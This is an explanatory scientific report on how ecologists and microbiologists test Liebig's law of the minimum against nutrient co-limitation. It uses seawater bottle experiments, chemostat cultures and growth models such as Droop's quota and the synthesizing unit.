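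Fertilisers can also contain more than the nutrient being tested. The stream experiment supplied phosphorus as potassium phosphate, and the potassium treatment in the Nutrient Network's plots also contains sulphur and, in the first year, micronutrients such as iron, copper and zinc. When grass responds to that treatment, the experiment can't show which of these elements the grass lacked. Separating them would take many more plots, because each extra nutrient doubles the number of treatments in a full factorial experiment. Testing three nutrients takes 8 treatments, and testing ten takes 1,024. Living things need more than 20 elements, and testing 20 of them in every combination would take over a million treatments.

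## Nutrient additions to seawater

Most of the marine experiments in Elser and colleagues' database took place in shallow coastal water and tested only nitrogen and phosphorus. In the open ocean, iron can also be scarce, because it barely dissolves in seawater and many regions get little of it from rivers or windblown dust. Phytoplankton, the drifting algae and bacteria that live on sunlight, need iron for photosynthesis. Oceanographers therefore test metals as well, usually by adding nutrients to bottles of seawater on board a ship.

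### How a bottle experiment works

For *Iron limitation of microbial phosphorus acquisition in the tropical North Atlantic*, Browning, Achterberg and colleagues (2017) towed a sampler two to three metres below the surface and pumped the water through acid-washed tubing into a container laboratory with filtered air. They took these precautions because the iron dose was only 2 nanomoles (about a tenth of a microgram) per litre, so a speck of rust in a control bottle could have given the algae as much iron as the treatment did. They also removed traces of metal from the nitrogen and phosphate solutions so that a bottle meant to receive only nitrogen would not also receive iron.

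Each treatment had three bottles, and three control bottles received no added nutrients. The bottles stood on deck for about 48 hours. Running seawater kept them at sea temperature, and screens let through about 30% of the daylight. Browning and colleagues then compared the chlorophyll in the treated bottles with that in the controls.

Experiments differ in length and in how much algae they start with, so the usual measure is net growth per day:

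net growth = ln(final chlorophyll / initial chlorophyll) / days

If chlorophyll doubles in two days, net growth is 0.35 per day.

Browning and Moore (2023), in *Global analysis of ocean phytoplankton nutrient limitation reveals high prevalence of co-limitation*, describe the assumptions behind nutrient addition experiments. Only the intended nutrient can change, so there must be no contamination and no important change in light. Losses to grazers, viruses and cell death can differ between bottles, but the difference must be smaller than the increase in growth from the added nutrient.

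Grazing can hide the effect of an added nutrient. Saito, Goepfert and Ritt (2008), in *Some thoughts on the concept of colimitation*, describe this happening with *Prochlorococcus*, a tiny photosynthetic bacterium, in waters short of iron. Added iron doubled its growth rate, but grazers ate the extra cells almost at once, so bottle tests showed no increase in cell numbers. Researchers discovered the iron shortage only when they measured how fast the cells were dividing. Saito and colleagues write that bottle tests are good at detecting a severe iron shortage but may be too crude to detect co-limitation reliably.

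### Nitrogen, iron and the waters in between

Browning and Moore compiled 159 assessments of nutrient limitation from around the world, nearly all with at least three bottles per treatment. Nitrogen was the primary limiting nutrient in 39% of them and iron in 32%. A nutrient counted as primary if adding it alone raised chlorophyll, so these figures include both single and serial limitation. In another 9%, chlorophyll rose only when nitrogen and iron were added together.

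In these experiments, the limiting nutrient varied with ocean circulation. Nitrogen is scarce in the Arctic in summer and in the subtropical gyres, large rotating current systems where a warm surface layer blocks the supply from below. Iron is scarce where deep water rises, because that water brings plenty of nitrogen but little iron. Waters short of both lie mostly between these regions. In parts of the Southern Ocean, manganese also limits growth, alone or with iron. Phosphorus was never the primary limiting nutrient, although adding it after nitrogen often increased growth further in the Mediterranean and the subtropical North Atlantic.

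Browning and Moore use "independent co-limitation" for cases where growth responds only to both nutrients together. Harpole and colleagues call this simultaneous co-limitation, and this report classifies the 9% that way. Browning and Moore mention hardly any cases in which each nutrient helps by itself, but one is a study in the northern North Pacific where zinc and iron each raised growth when added alone.

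Serial limitation or some form of co-limitation appeared in 43% of the experiments. The true share may be higher, since many experiments could not have detected either. Most Southern Ocean experiments added only iron, and very few experiments anywhere added zinc, silicic acid or vitamin B12 alone. But a high share is compatible with the law of the minimum as long as nearly all the cases are serial limitation or simultaneous co-limitation.

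The evidence for iron comes from experiments in the open sea as well as in bottles. According to *Iron (III) emissions from seawater desalination plants*, Martin and Fitzwater proposed that a lack of iron limits growth in large parts of the ocean where nitrogen and phosphorus are plentiful. Researchers tested this by fertilising patches of ocean, first in the equatorial Pacific and later in the Southern Ocean and the subarctic Pacific. Chlorophyll or photosynthesis rose in the ten such experiments that Browning and Moore include, which used patches kilometres across. These results answer the objection that bottles shut out large grazers. However, each experiment was unreplicated, and one that adds only iron can't distinguish single from serial limitation.

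In a June 2023 experiment off the west coast of North America, reported in *Mixotrophy as an alternative strategy under iron-limited upwelling conditions* (2026), some bottles of seawater received iron, others received a compound that binds iron so that algae can't easily use it, and others were left untreated. After a week, the algae had used almost all the nitrate in the iron-fed and untreated bottles, but very little where the iron was bound. This shows that the algae needed iron to use the nitrate, but not that iron was limiting in the untreated water, which evidently held enough for the algae to use nearly all the nitrate.

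### Growth with one, two and three added nutrients

Browning and Moore also calculated net growth for 765 treatments and grouped them by the number of nutrients added. The last column shows each group's mean as a change in chlorophyll over a two-day experiment.

| Nutrients added | Mean net growth per day | Standard deviation | Chlorophyll after two days (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
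| 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 4.3 |

The means rise steadily with the number of added nutrients, but that number accounts for only 21% of the variation. Many bottles with one added nutrient lost chlorophyll, either because that nutrient wasn't the one limiting growth or because grazers ate more than the algae produced. Where there is little algae at the start, it also has more room to grow before the added nutrients run out.

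Temperature explains some of the trend. Algae can grow faster in warm water, and the treatments with several nutrients came mostly from warm seas. To correct for this, Browning and Moore divided each growth rate by the fastest rate expected at that temperature,

maximum growth = 0.59 × e^(0.0633T)

where T is in degrees Celsius. The maximum is 0.81 per day at 5°C and 2.9 at 25°C, so net growth of 0.4 per day is about half the maximum in cold water but only a seventh in warm water. After the correction growth still rose with the number of nutrients, but the number explained only 15% of the variation.

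Browning and Moore interpret the trend as a sign that surface waters are often close to co-limitation, but averages can be misleading, as they were with the two ponds. If half of all waters were short only of nitrogen and half only of iron, and relieving the shortage raised the growth rate by 0.4 per day, then adding one nutrient at random would raise it by 0.2 on average and adding both would raise it by 0.4. These figures are close to the observed means for one and two nutrients. The comparisons within individual experiments, which produced the 43%, are better evidence.

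### Predicting the limiting nutrient from the water

If the law of the minimum holds, it should be possible to identify the limiting nutrient without growing phytoplankton. Browning and Moore divided each nutrient's concentration in the seawater by the average amount phytoplankton need, and took the nutrient with the lowest ratio as the most deficient. They assumed that for every atom of phosphorus, cells need 16 atoms of nitrogen, 0.0075 of iron, 0.0028 of manganese, 0.0008 of zinc and 0.00019 of cobalt.

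The table applies this to two invented samples, with concentrations in nanomoles per litre.

| | Nitrogen | Phosphorus | Iron | Most deficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gyre water: concentration | 100 | 20 | 0.2 | |
| Gyre water: divided by need | 6 | 20 | 27 | Nitrogen |
| Upwelled water: concentration | 5,000 | 400 | 0.1 | |
| Upwelled water: divided by need | 313 | 400 | 13 | Iron |

The calculation correctly predicted the limiting nutrient in 73.6% of experiments. In another 15.7%, two nutrients were co-limiting and the calculation had predicted one of them. In 9.3%, no added nutrient raised growth, perhaps because low light, cold or grazing limited the algae's growth. The prediction was clearly wrong in one experiment, and in one other nobody had measured the limiting nutrient.

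This strongly supports the minimum rule as a practical tool. Guessing nitrogen every time would have been right in only about 39% of cases. However, the test was easier than it sounds. Many studies measured only nitrogen, phosphorus and iron, and phosphorus was never the primary limit, so the choice was often between nitrogen and iron.

The method can't account for the 15.7% because picking the lowest number always yields a single nutrient, even when two are needed. Treating near-ties as co-limitation would be unreliable, since concentrations measure what the algae have left over rather than what reaches them. Across one part of the western North Pacific, experimental results changed from nitrogen limitation to simultaneous co-limitation by nitrogen and iron, while the ratio of the two in the surface water stayed low. The change was due to the nitrogen supply from below, which the algae used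 up as it arrived. Cells can also change how much of each element they contain, and some can use organic forms of nitrogen and phosphorus that the measurements leave out.

Predicting how much the algae will grow is much harder than identifying the nutrient that limits their growth. The ratio of nitrogen to iron in the water explained 24% of the variation in the response to iron and 20% in the response to nitrogen. The temperature correction raised the first figure to 33% and lowered the second to 3%.

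### The edge of the South Atlantic gyre

The best example of simultaneous co-limitation comes from the waters between the Benguela upwelling off south-western Africa and the South Atlantic gyre. In *Nutrient co-limitation at the boundary of an oceanic gyre*, Browning, Achterberg and colleagues (2017) tested every combination of nitrogen, iron and cobalt at nine sites there, as well as nitrogen and iron with vitamin B12, which contains cobalt. (They didn't add nitrogen at two other sites near the coast, where it was already abundant.) Two of the nine sites responded to nitrogen, with no further gain from iron. Three showed serial limitation by nitrogen and iron. At the other four, chlorophyll rose significantly only when nitrogen and iron were added together.

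At three of those four sites, neither nitrogen nor iron alone had a significant effect, but adding both raised chlorophyll to between 21 and 38 times the control level within 48 hours. At three sites, adding cobalt or vitamin B12 as well increased chlorophyll a further two to three times. Nitrogen and iron were therefore co-limiting, and cobalt was the next limiting nutrient.

*Heme b distributions through the Atlantic Ocean* provides separate evidence for the role of iron. It reports measurements, from the same region, of heme b, an iron-containing compound in cells. The ratio of heme b to carbon was below the value that marks iron-starved phytoplankton in the laboratory. This method avoids the problems of incubating seawater in bottles, but it gives no information about nitrogen.

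The chlorophyll totals don't show the large differences between organisms. Most of the growth came from larger cells, especially diatoms (algae with glass-like shells), and the community became less diverse. The small photosynthetic bacteria did not increase in number and sometimes declined, but their pigment per cell generally rose, which suggests that they had also been short of nutrients.

Browning and colleagues simulated the experiments with both the minimum rule and the product rule, and each reproduced the growth reasonably well, so these data do not clearly favor either rule. One likely reason is that the simulations treated each bottle as a closed system with a fixed stock of nutrients. That stock caps growth under either formula, as it does in Nijland and colleagues' crop model when losses are small.

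Nitrogen is scarce on one side of the co-limited zone and iron on the other, so the two must be equally scarce somewhere in between. The zone's width is therefore more informative than its existence. If all phytoplankton had the same fixed needs, the zone would be narrow. In a global ocean model, about 2% of the surface had nitrogen-to-iron ratios in the range where Browning and colleagues had found simultaneous co-limitation. Field measurements suggested that co-limited waters might be about four times as common. Browning and colleagues attribute the difference to real phytoplankton varying more in their needs and ways of obtaining nutrients than those in the model. The estimate is rough because it applies a range of ratios from a few sites to the whole ocean, and the North Pacific results show that the ratio can be misleading.

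### Three relations between nutrients inside a cell

Bottle results describe how a community responds, but not why. Saito and colleagues instead classify pairs of nutrients by their roles in the cell.

**Independent nutrients**, such as nitrogen and phosphorus, have separate roles. This is another meaning of "independent", and it doesn't imply that growth responds to each nutrient alone. Growth might follow the minimum rule or the product rule. Saito and colleagues point out that the dispute over Liebig's law concerns only such pairs.

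**Substitutable nutrients** can do the same job. Many algae have an enzyme for acquiring carbon that works with either zinc or cobalt. If the two metals replace each other perfectly, growth as a fraction of its maximum is

(z + c) / (1 + z + c)

where z and c are the supplies of zinc and cobalt, each measured in units of the amount that would by itself allow half the maximum growth. With 0.5 units of each, growth is 50% of the maximum. One more unit of either metal raises it to 67%, and one more unit of both raises it to 75%. A single species therefore responds to each metal alone, and the joint gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains. In practice the replacement is often only partial, because cells also use each metal for jobs that the other can't do.

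**Dependent nutrients** are pairs in which a cell needs one to acquire the other. Algae short of zinc make less of the carbon-acquiring enzyme, so they need more dissolved carbon to grow at the same rate. In the formula that Saito and colleagues use, growth as a fraction of its maximum is

k / (k + 1 + 1/z)

where k is the supply of carbon and z the supply of zinc, again in suitable units. With one unit of each, growth is 33% of the maximum. Doubling the carbon raises it to 50%, and so does supplying unlimited zinc. Nitrogen and phosphorus may not be entirely separate either, since *Nitrogen status exerts dynamic control over phosphorus sensing and acquisition via PSR1* (2025) reports that a diatom's nitrogen supply affects how it detects and takes up phosphorus.

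A single organism can show independent co-limitation when one nutrient can replace the other or help the cell obtain it. The pattern is therefore evidence against Liebig's law of the minimum only if neither nutrient can do either of these things.

*Community Interaction Co-limitation* (Bannon, Rapp and Bertrand, 2022) adds a case in which a nutrient shortage in one group of organisms limits another group. About half of eukaryotic algae need vitamin B12, which only certain bacteria and archaea can make from scratch. If those microbes lack cobalt, the algae run short of the vitamin. The South Atlantic results partly fit this explanation. At three sites, adding cobalt and adding vitamin B12 had indistinguishable effects, as expected if microbes were using the cobalt to make the vitamin. At another site only cobalt helped, so it must have had some other use there.

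### Iron as a route to phosphorus

The tropical North Atlantic illustrates how microbes' use of one nutrient can depend on another. Saharan dust brings iron, which lets some microbes convert nitrogen gas into usable forms. Their growth uses up most of the phosphate. Much more phosphorus remains in dissolved organic compounds, but microbes can use it only after enzymes called alkaline phosphatases release the phosphate. The two most widespread bacterial forms of the enzyme contain iron. A microbe surrounded by organic phosphorus could therefore be short of phosphate because it lacks iron.

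Browning and colleagues ran eight experiments across this region in 2015 and measured the activity of the enzymes as well as chlorophyll. Adding phosphate often reduced the activity, since microbes with easy access to phosphate need the enzymes less. Adding nitrogen raised it to between 1.75 and 2.6 times the control in four experiments, presumably because microbes that were no longer short of nitrogen needed more phosphorus. Iron appeared to raise it in all three western experiments, and in one of them iron alone raised it to 7.2 times the control. In the east, beneath the dust plume, they found no sign that metals limited the enzymes.

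These results support the link from iron to the enzymes, but not the link from the enzymes to growth. Chlorophyll in the region depended mainly on nitrogen, with phosphorus sometimes co-limiting. The site with the 7.2-fold increase received no nitrogen in any treatment, so phytoplankton short of nitrogen might not have grown even if iron had given them more phosphate. Browning and Moore distinguish stress, a cell's physiological response to a shortage, from limitation, in which more of the nutrient would raise growth. *Prochlorococcus* in the North Atlantic carries many genes for coping with scarce phosphorus, yet nitrogen limits its growth in experiments. The ability to use organic phosphorus may keep phosphorus from becoming the primary limit.

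### Coastal waters and changing supplies

Near land, rivers and sewage can change which nutrient is scarce. In *Serial nitrogen-phosphate co-limitation controls the primary productivity in the transitional waters*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied water off an island near China's Pearl River Estuary. The water had too little phosphate for their instrument to detect, so they couldn't use the nitrogen-to-phosphorus ratio to identify the limiting nutrient. Instead, they added urea (a source of nitrogen), phosphate or both to 20-litre buckets and measured chlorophyll after 68 hours.

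| Treatment | Chlorophyll (micrograms per litre) |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 2.2–3.1 |
| Phosphate | About the same as with nothing added |
| Urea | 5.3–12.1 |
| Urea and phosphate | 16.1–21.3 |

This is serial limitation, with nitrogen first, even though phosphate was undetectable. The product rule fits poorly, because phosphate alone had no effect on chlorophyll and so should have added nothing to the effect of urea, yet every bucket with both nutrients had more chlorophyll than any bucket with urea alone. But the experiment was small. The tide destroyed one control bucket and one urea bucket, leaving two of each, and Liu and colleagues warn that the result may not hold in other seasons or elsewhere in the bay. Phosphate alone mainly benefited bacteria that don't photosynthesise, and chlorophyll measurements don't detect that response.

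Phosphorus can be the primary limit on growth in some enclosed seas. *Rapid change of limiting nutrient in the Gulf of Bothnia* (2026) reports tests at ten stations in the northern Baltic, where phosphorus limited growth in the north and nitrogen limited it at other stations. The water samples received nitrogen, phosphorus or silicon alone, or all three together. Because no sample received just two nutrients, the tests can identify the primary limit but not which nutrient would limit growth next.

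The supply of nutrients in the open ocean may also be changing. Ocean Carbon & Biogeochemistry's *The ocean is shifting toward phosphorus limitation* (2025) summarises an analysis of more than 30,000 depth profiles of nitrate and phosphate from 1972 to 2022. Phosphate in the upper ocean has mostly declined, while nitrate has not followed the same trend. These profiles are evidence about supply and don't test what limits growth. Phosphorus would become the primary limit only if it became scarcer than nitrogen relative to what phytoplankton need. The iron supply is changing too. *Anthropogenic iron alters the spring phytoplankton bloom in the North Pacific* (Hawco, Conway and colleagues, 2025) reports that iron from human activity already affects the spring bloom between the subtropical and subarctic North Pacific. A map of limiting nutrients based on past experiments may therefore go out of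 date even if the law of the minimum holds.

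## Laboratory cultures of single species

A bottle of seawater holds many species, so if algal growth responds to both nitrogen and iron, one species may be short of nitrogen and another short of iron. A laboratory culture of a single species rules out that explanation. If its growth still responds to each of two nutrients added alone, the cause must lie inside the cells or in differences between cells of the same strain.

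### Growth rate, final yield and the chemostat

In a closed flask, microbes start with plenty of every nutrient and grow until one runs out. *The last generation of bacterial growth in limiting nutrient* reports that *E. coli* doubled about every 59 minutes at every ammonium concentration tested, from 0.2 to 18.7 millimoles per litre. With less ammonium, the bacteria stopped growing sooner and at a lower density. Nitrogen therefore limited how much they grew (the yield) but not how fast (the rate). Held and Manhart (2024), in *Are microbes colimited by multiple resources?*, compare this to a car, whose air intake may limit its speed while its fuel limits its range.

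Microbiologists use a chemostat to study cells that are permanently short of a nutrient. It is a stirred vessel that receives fresh medium at a steady rate and loses culture at the same rate. If 0.1 litres an hour flow through a one-litre vessel, a tenth of the cells wash out each hour. Cells that grow faster than this accumulate and use up the scarce nutrient, which slows their growth until it only replaces the losses. The pump therefore sets the growth rate, here one doubling every 6.9 hours. Egli (2015), in *Microbial growth and physiology*, notes that such a culture can stay stable for weeks. Because the pump fixes the growth rate, adding more of a limiting nutrient to the inflow increases the biomass, not the growth rate.

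### Droop's cell quota and Rhee's switch

The marine biologist M. R. Droop related the growth of algae to the amount of nutrient inside each cell, the cell quota, instead of the concentration in the water. His equation is

growth rate = m(1 − q/Q)

where Q is the quota, q is the smallest quota at which the cell can live, and m is the rate that the cell would approach with an unlimited quota. A cell with twice the minimum quota grows at half of m, and one with four times the minimum grows at three quarters of m. The equation allows for storage, since a cell can take up phosphate today and grow on it tomorrow. It works well for a single nutrient. In *Coupling and uncoupling of triglyceride and beta-carotene production by Dunaliella salina*, it accurately predicted the growth of algae short of nitrogen, except at very low growth rates, where other factors may have limited growth too.

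For two nutrients, Droop calculated the growth rate that each quota would allow and took the lower. In 1974 he tested this on the alga *Monochrysis*, varying the supplies of phosphorus and vitamin B12, and found that the minimum rule described growth better than multiplying the two terms.

In 1978 G-Yull Rhee ran a more direct test with the green alga *Scenedesmus*. Rhee held the growth rate of chemostat cultures constant and varied the ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus atoms in the inflow from about 5 to 80. Nitrogen alone limited growth below a ratio of about 30, and phosphorus alone limited it above that. Rhee found no additive or multiplicative effect of the two shortages.

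Droop's equation shows why this counted as support for the minimum rule. Suppose the pump holds growth at half of m. Under the minimum rule, cells at the switching point need twice the minimum quota of each nutrient, just as cells short of only one nutrient need twice its minimum quota. If the two terms multiplied, each would have to be about 0.71, and the cells would need 3.4 times the minimum quota of both nutrients, 71% more than under the minimum rule. A difference that large should be easy to see. Rhee's result is good evidence against the product rule in this alga, but a weaker interaction near the switching point could have gone unnoticed.

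Droop's data have a similar weakness. *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum* refitted them with three formulas, and all three fitted almost equally well. Most of Droop's cultures were far shorter of one nutrient than of the other, and the formulas give nearly the same results in such conditions. The minimum rule fitted one group of cells only with an m of 17.2 per day, which is a doubling every 58 minutes. The best-fitting formula gave an m of 4.15, a doubling every four hours. No cell reaches m, so neither figure is a measured rate, but the gap shows that a close fit can reveal little about the cell.

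### Molecules that wait for partners

The best-fitting formula was the synthesizing unit, which the Dutch theoretical biologist Bas Kooijman proposed in 1998. It treats the cell's growth machinery as one large enzyme that joins a molecule of A to a molecule of B. The molecules arrive at random. Once one occupies its place, the unit rejects others of the same kind until a molecule of the other kind arrives.

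Suppose molecules A and B each arrive at a synthesizing unit every 10 minutes on average, and joining them takes another 10 minutes. The first molecule of either kind arrives after 5 minutes on average. Because arrivals are random, its partner takes another 10 minutes on average, however long the unit has already waited. Each cycle therefore averages 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 minutes. The minimum rule includes only the wait for the scarcer molecule, which gives 10 + 10 = 20 minutes. With equal supplies, the unit makes 2.4 products an hour, 20% fewer than the 3 that the minimum rule predicts.

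In general, growth as a fraction of its maximum is

1 / (1 + 1/a + 1/b − 1/(a + b))

where a and b are the two supplies, each measured in units of the amount that would allow half the maximum rate if the other were unlimited. The corresponding minimum rule is

min(a/(1 + a), b/(1 + b))

| Supply of A | Supply of B | Minimum rule | Synthesizing unit | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.1% | 6.3% | 31% |
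| 1 | 1 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 9 | 9 | 90% | 86% | 5% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 46% | 8% |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 49.8% | 0.5% |

For equal supplies the shortfall approaches one third when both are very scarce and disappears when both are plentiful. It also shrinks quickly as the supplies become unequal. (Against the sharp-cornered rule min(1, a, b), the unit falls short by 60% when both supplies are 1, but most of that gap would exist with a single nutrient, since random arrival already rounds off the corner.)

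Rhee could have missed the shortfall because it is small. If the part of the quota above the minimum counts as the supply, cells growing at half of m would need 2.5 times the minimum quota of each nutrient at the switching point, 25% more than under the minimum rule. The difference would be smaller at other ratios.

A single synthesizing unit can also show independent co-limitation, even though A and B are both essential. Starting from supplies of 1 and 1, doubling either one raises growth by 15%, and doubling both raises it by 43%. Under Harpole and colleagues' threshold of 38.5%, the same result would count as simultaneous co-limitation, because only the increase from doubling both exceeds the threshold.

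If the molecules must bind in a fixed order, A then B, the two waits add up and the cycle takes 30 minutes. This gives the additive model, 1/(1 + 1/a + 1/b), which has the same form as the sum of reciprocals that Nijland and Schouls proposed for crops.

*Finding Liebig's law of the minimum* also fitted the formulas to three species of marsh plant that Shaver and Melillo had grown in pots with varying nitrogen and phosphorus. The minimum rule fitted poorly, especially for cattails at the second harvest, and the synthesizing unit fitted slightly better than the additive model. These pots are more informative than Droop's cultures because more of them were short of both nutrients. The theoretical case for the synthesizing unit is less secure because it treats a whole plant or cell as one enzyme.

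### Chemostats short of both carbon and nitrogen

Chemostat experiments provide another kind of evidence against a sharp switch between limiting nutrients. Egli describes the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* growing at a rate of 0.1 per hour, with glycerol as its carbon source and ammonium as its nitrogen source. The nitrogen in the inflow stays constant while the carbon increases step by step.

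Up to about 8 grams of carbon per gram of nitrogen, the cells use all the carbon and leave some ammonium behind, so carbon is limiting. Above about 16, they use all the ammonium and leave some carbon behind, so nitrogen is limiting. Between these ratios, they use up both, storing the extra carbon in reserves such as glycogen, and biomass keeps rising until the reserves are full.

The edges of this zone depend on how far the cells can change their composition. When carbon is limiting, microbes typically make about 8 grams of dry biomass per gram of nitrogen and 1 gram per gram of carbon, which puts the lower edge at a carbon-to-nitrogen ratio of about 8 by weight. Cells full of reserves can make 20 grams or more per gram of nitrogen, so the upper edge is much higher. Nitrogen can make up 5% to 17% of a microbe's dry weight. If this percentage were fixed, the two edges would coincide and the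 culture would switch sharply between carbon and nitrogen limitation, as in the barrel.

The zone is narrow at fast growth and widens as growth slows. It also moves towards carbon-rich media, because slow-growing cells use a larger share of their carbon to stay alive. Speeding up the pump can therefore be enough to switch a culture from carbon limitation to nitrogen limitation in a medium with a ratio of about 7.

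Egli reports similar zones in a range of bacteria and yeasts. *Metabolic Fluxes of Nitrogen and Pyrophosphate in Chemostat Cultures of Clostridium thermocellum* found one by accident, in cultures that were meant to be short only of nitrogen but were also short of their sugar. The yeast in *Existence of a scaling relation in continuous cultures of Scheffersomyces stipitis* had an intermediate zone for glucose and oxygen, in which it made ethanol without wasting glucose. Oxygen is not a building material that the cell can store, so this zone needs a different explanation from the one for carbon and nitrogen.

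Microbiologists usually identify the zone where both nutrients are limiting by finding almost none of either left over, rather than by adding each one and measuring the response. If an inflow contains 12 grams of carbon and 1 gram of nitrogen, and each gram of carbon makes a gram of biomass, the culture yields 12 grams. Raising the nitrogen to 1.5 grams would still yield 12 grams, but with more protein and less reserve. Only carbon limits the culture's dry weight, while nitrogen limits its protein. The zone is therefore strong evidence that cells can vary their composition, but weaker evidence that both nutrients limit the same measure of growth.

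Some of Egli's other examples fit the minimum rule well. When experimenters raised one nutrient at a time in chemostat cultures of a bacterium and a yeast, biomass rose linearly with carbon, nitrogen or phosphorus and then levelled off abruptly. With magnesium or sulphur it levelled off gradually, which Egli takes as a possible sign that two or more factors were acting at once.

### A graded measure of limitation

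All the classifications so far treat a nutrient as either limiting or not. Held, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Nutrient colimitation is a quantitative, dynamic property of microbial populations*, replaced this with a limitation coefficient, the percentage change in growth for a one percent change in a resource. For small changes,

L = (ΔG/G) / (ΔR/R)

where G is growth and R is the amount of the resource. If 1% more glucose raises growth by 0.3%, the coefficient for glucose is 0.3. Under the straight-line minimum rule, the scarcest resource has a coefficient of 1 until the plateau, and every other resource has 0. In a synthesizing unit with both supplies at 1, each has 0.3. Held and colleagues also combined the coefficients into an effective number of limiting processes, which measures how widely the limitation is spread.

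Measuring the coefficients requires a scan, which is a grid of cultures covering many concentrations of both nutrients. A factorial experiment compares only one starting point with one dose of each nutrient. Held and Manhart point out that the same organism can show single limitation, serial limitation or co-limitation depending on that starting point.

Held and colleagues grew *E. coli* across a range of glucose and ammonium concentrations and measured growth rate and final yield. *Nutrient Colimitation as a Quantitative, Dynamic Property of Microbial Populations*, a summary of the work, reports that the bacteria were co-limited even under common laboratory conditions, including M9, a standard medium. Models that allow co-limitation explained the data better than those that don't. The better models included the Poisson arrival time model, also called the synthesizing unit, and the worse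 ones included Blackman's model, a straight line followed by a plateau. Blackman's model is easier to outperform than a minimum of smooth curves. Held and Manhart say that the few existing growth-rate scans of this kind generally count against the smooth version too, but that measurement errors are too large to tell the co-limitation models apart.

Rate and yield were co-limited to different degrees. The rate depends on the concentrations around the cell at that moment, while the yield depends on the total supplied. For yield, Held and Manhart give a formula with an adjustable corner,

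yield = (A^q + B^q)^(1/q)

where A and B are the yields that each nutrient would allow alone and q is a negative number. If A and B are both 1, the yield is 0.5 when q is −1 and 0.93 when q is −10, and it approaches the minimum rule's value of 1 as q becomes more negative. Nobody has yet tied q to a mechanism in the cell, so a fitted value describes the bend without explaining it.

Co-limitation of yield in M9 medium is plausible. Egli calculated that one common version, with 4 grams of glucose per litre, has enough carbon for 1.6 grams of biomass and enough nitrogen for 1.7. With 10 grams of glucose, which many laboratories use, nitrogen runs out first.

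The growth rate is probably co-limited only at much lower concentrations. In the flasks where the cultures doubled every 59 minutes, the ammonium concentration varied 94-fold, but the doubling time varied by only about 4 minutes either way. Even if ammonium caused all of that variation, its average coefficient for the growth rate was only about 0.03.

The coefficients also change as a culture uses up its nutrients. The table shows two imaginary cultures that obey the synthesizing-unit formula and consume equal units of glucose and ammonium. The first starts with 20 units of glucose and 12 of ammonium, and the second with 12 of each.

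| Units of each used | Uneven culture: glucose | Uneven culture: ammonium | Even culture: each nutrient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 11.5 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

At first, neither nutrient limits growth much in either culture. The uneven culture ends up limited almost entirely by ammonium, while the even one becomes increasingly co-limited. Tests at the start and near the end could therefore support different conclusions about the same cells.

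Held and colleagues also estimated limitation in nature by comparing nutrient concentrations in the environment with the concentrations at which microbes grow at half their maximum rate. They found substantial co-limitation for phosphate, nitrate and ammonium among marine microbes, and less in fresh water and the gut. These estimates need a formula for combining nutrients, so they can't be used to test that formula.

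### What the wider record on microbes contains

Held and Manhart's review collected 71 earlier tests of co-limitation in natural samples, 55% of which reported it. They contrast this with the 28% in Harpole and colleagues' count and suggest that researchers are finding co-limitation more often as evidence grows. The comparison is weak because Harpole and colleagues applied one strict definition to every experiment, while the 55% relies on each study's own standard. All 71 tests also used factorial nutrient additions to whole communities, so they provide little evidence about single species.

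In *Non-Redfield, nutrient synergy and flexible internal elemental stoichiometry in a marine bacterium*, the minimum rule matched the growth of *Phaeobacter inhibens* only when ammonium was below about 1 millimole per litre. At higher levels, the bacteria mostly grew more than predicted. The synthesizing unit can't explain the extra growth, because it always predicts less growth than the minimum rule with the same settings. The discrepancy may be partly due to the method. The predictions used the median response to each nutrient, and if those medians included cultures short of the other nutrient, they would underestimate the growth each nutrient alone could support.

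### A barrel with terraced staves

Waiting times are one reason for a gradual bend. Yamagishi and Hatakeyama (2025), in *Global constraint principle for microbial growth laws*, offer another, which is that a cell can use more than one recipe for growth. They assume that evolution has tuned the cell to grow as fast as its resources allow, and write its metabolism as an optimisation problem:

maximise growth, subject to

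- production = use, for every substance that stays inside the cell
- net use ≤ intake, for every nutrient
- total demand ≤ capacity, for enzymes, membrane area and other shared resources

The global constraint principle is that as one nutrient becomes more plentiful, other limits take effect one after another, and each further unit of the nutrient adds less growth.

A hypothetical cell has 8 units of protein and can respire or ferment glucose. Respiring one unit of glucose gives 1 unit of growth and ties up 4 units of protein, while fermenting it gives 0.4 units of growth and ties up 1 unit of protein.

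| Glucose supply | Best plan | Growth | Gain per extra unit of glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Respire everything | 0 to 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 to 8 | Replace respiration with fermentation step by step | 2.0 to 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Above 8 | Ferment 8 units and leave the rest | 3.2 | 0 |

In the middle range, glucose and protein both limit growth. With 5 units of glucose, the cell grows at 2.6. One more unit of either glucose or protein raises this to 2.8, and one more of each raises it to 3.0. This is independent co-limitation in a single uniform organism, with no random waiting. If the cell could only respire, growth would follow the minimum rule, min(glucose, protein/4). Co-limitation arises because the second recipe lets the cell save protein by using more glucose, even though it can't grow without both.

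Yamagishi and Hatakeyama proved that any cell of this kind has a growth curve that never falls and never steepens as a nutrient increases. A cell with more glucose can still do whatever it did with less, so growth can't fall. The curve can't steepen because the cell can mix two ways of running its metabolism, and a half-and-half mixture needs the average of their nutrient supplies and gives at least the average of their growth rates. Simulations of *E. coli* metabolism gave curves of this shape whether the shared limit was protein, space inside the cell or membrane area. Membrane area could also link two nutrients directly, since transporters for one take up room that the cell could use for the other. *Independent Colimitation for Carbon Dioxide and Inorganic Phosphorus* applies that idea to uptake by algae.

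Yamagishi and Hatakeyama extended Liebig's picture by drawing a barrel whose staves step outwards like terraces. The water represents the nutrient under study, and its height represents the growth rate. Each terrace marks the height at which another resource begins to run short. The barrel is wider above each terrace, so the same amount of water raises the level less. In the ordinary barrel, the other resources matter only when the water reaches the rim.

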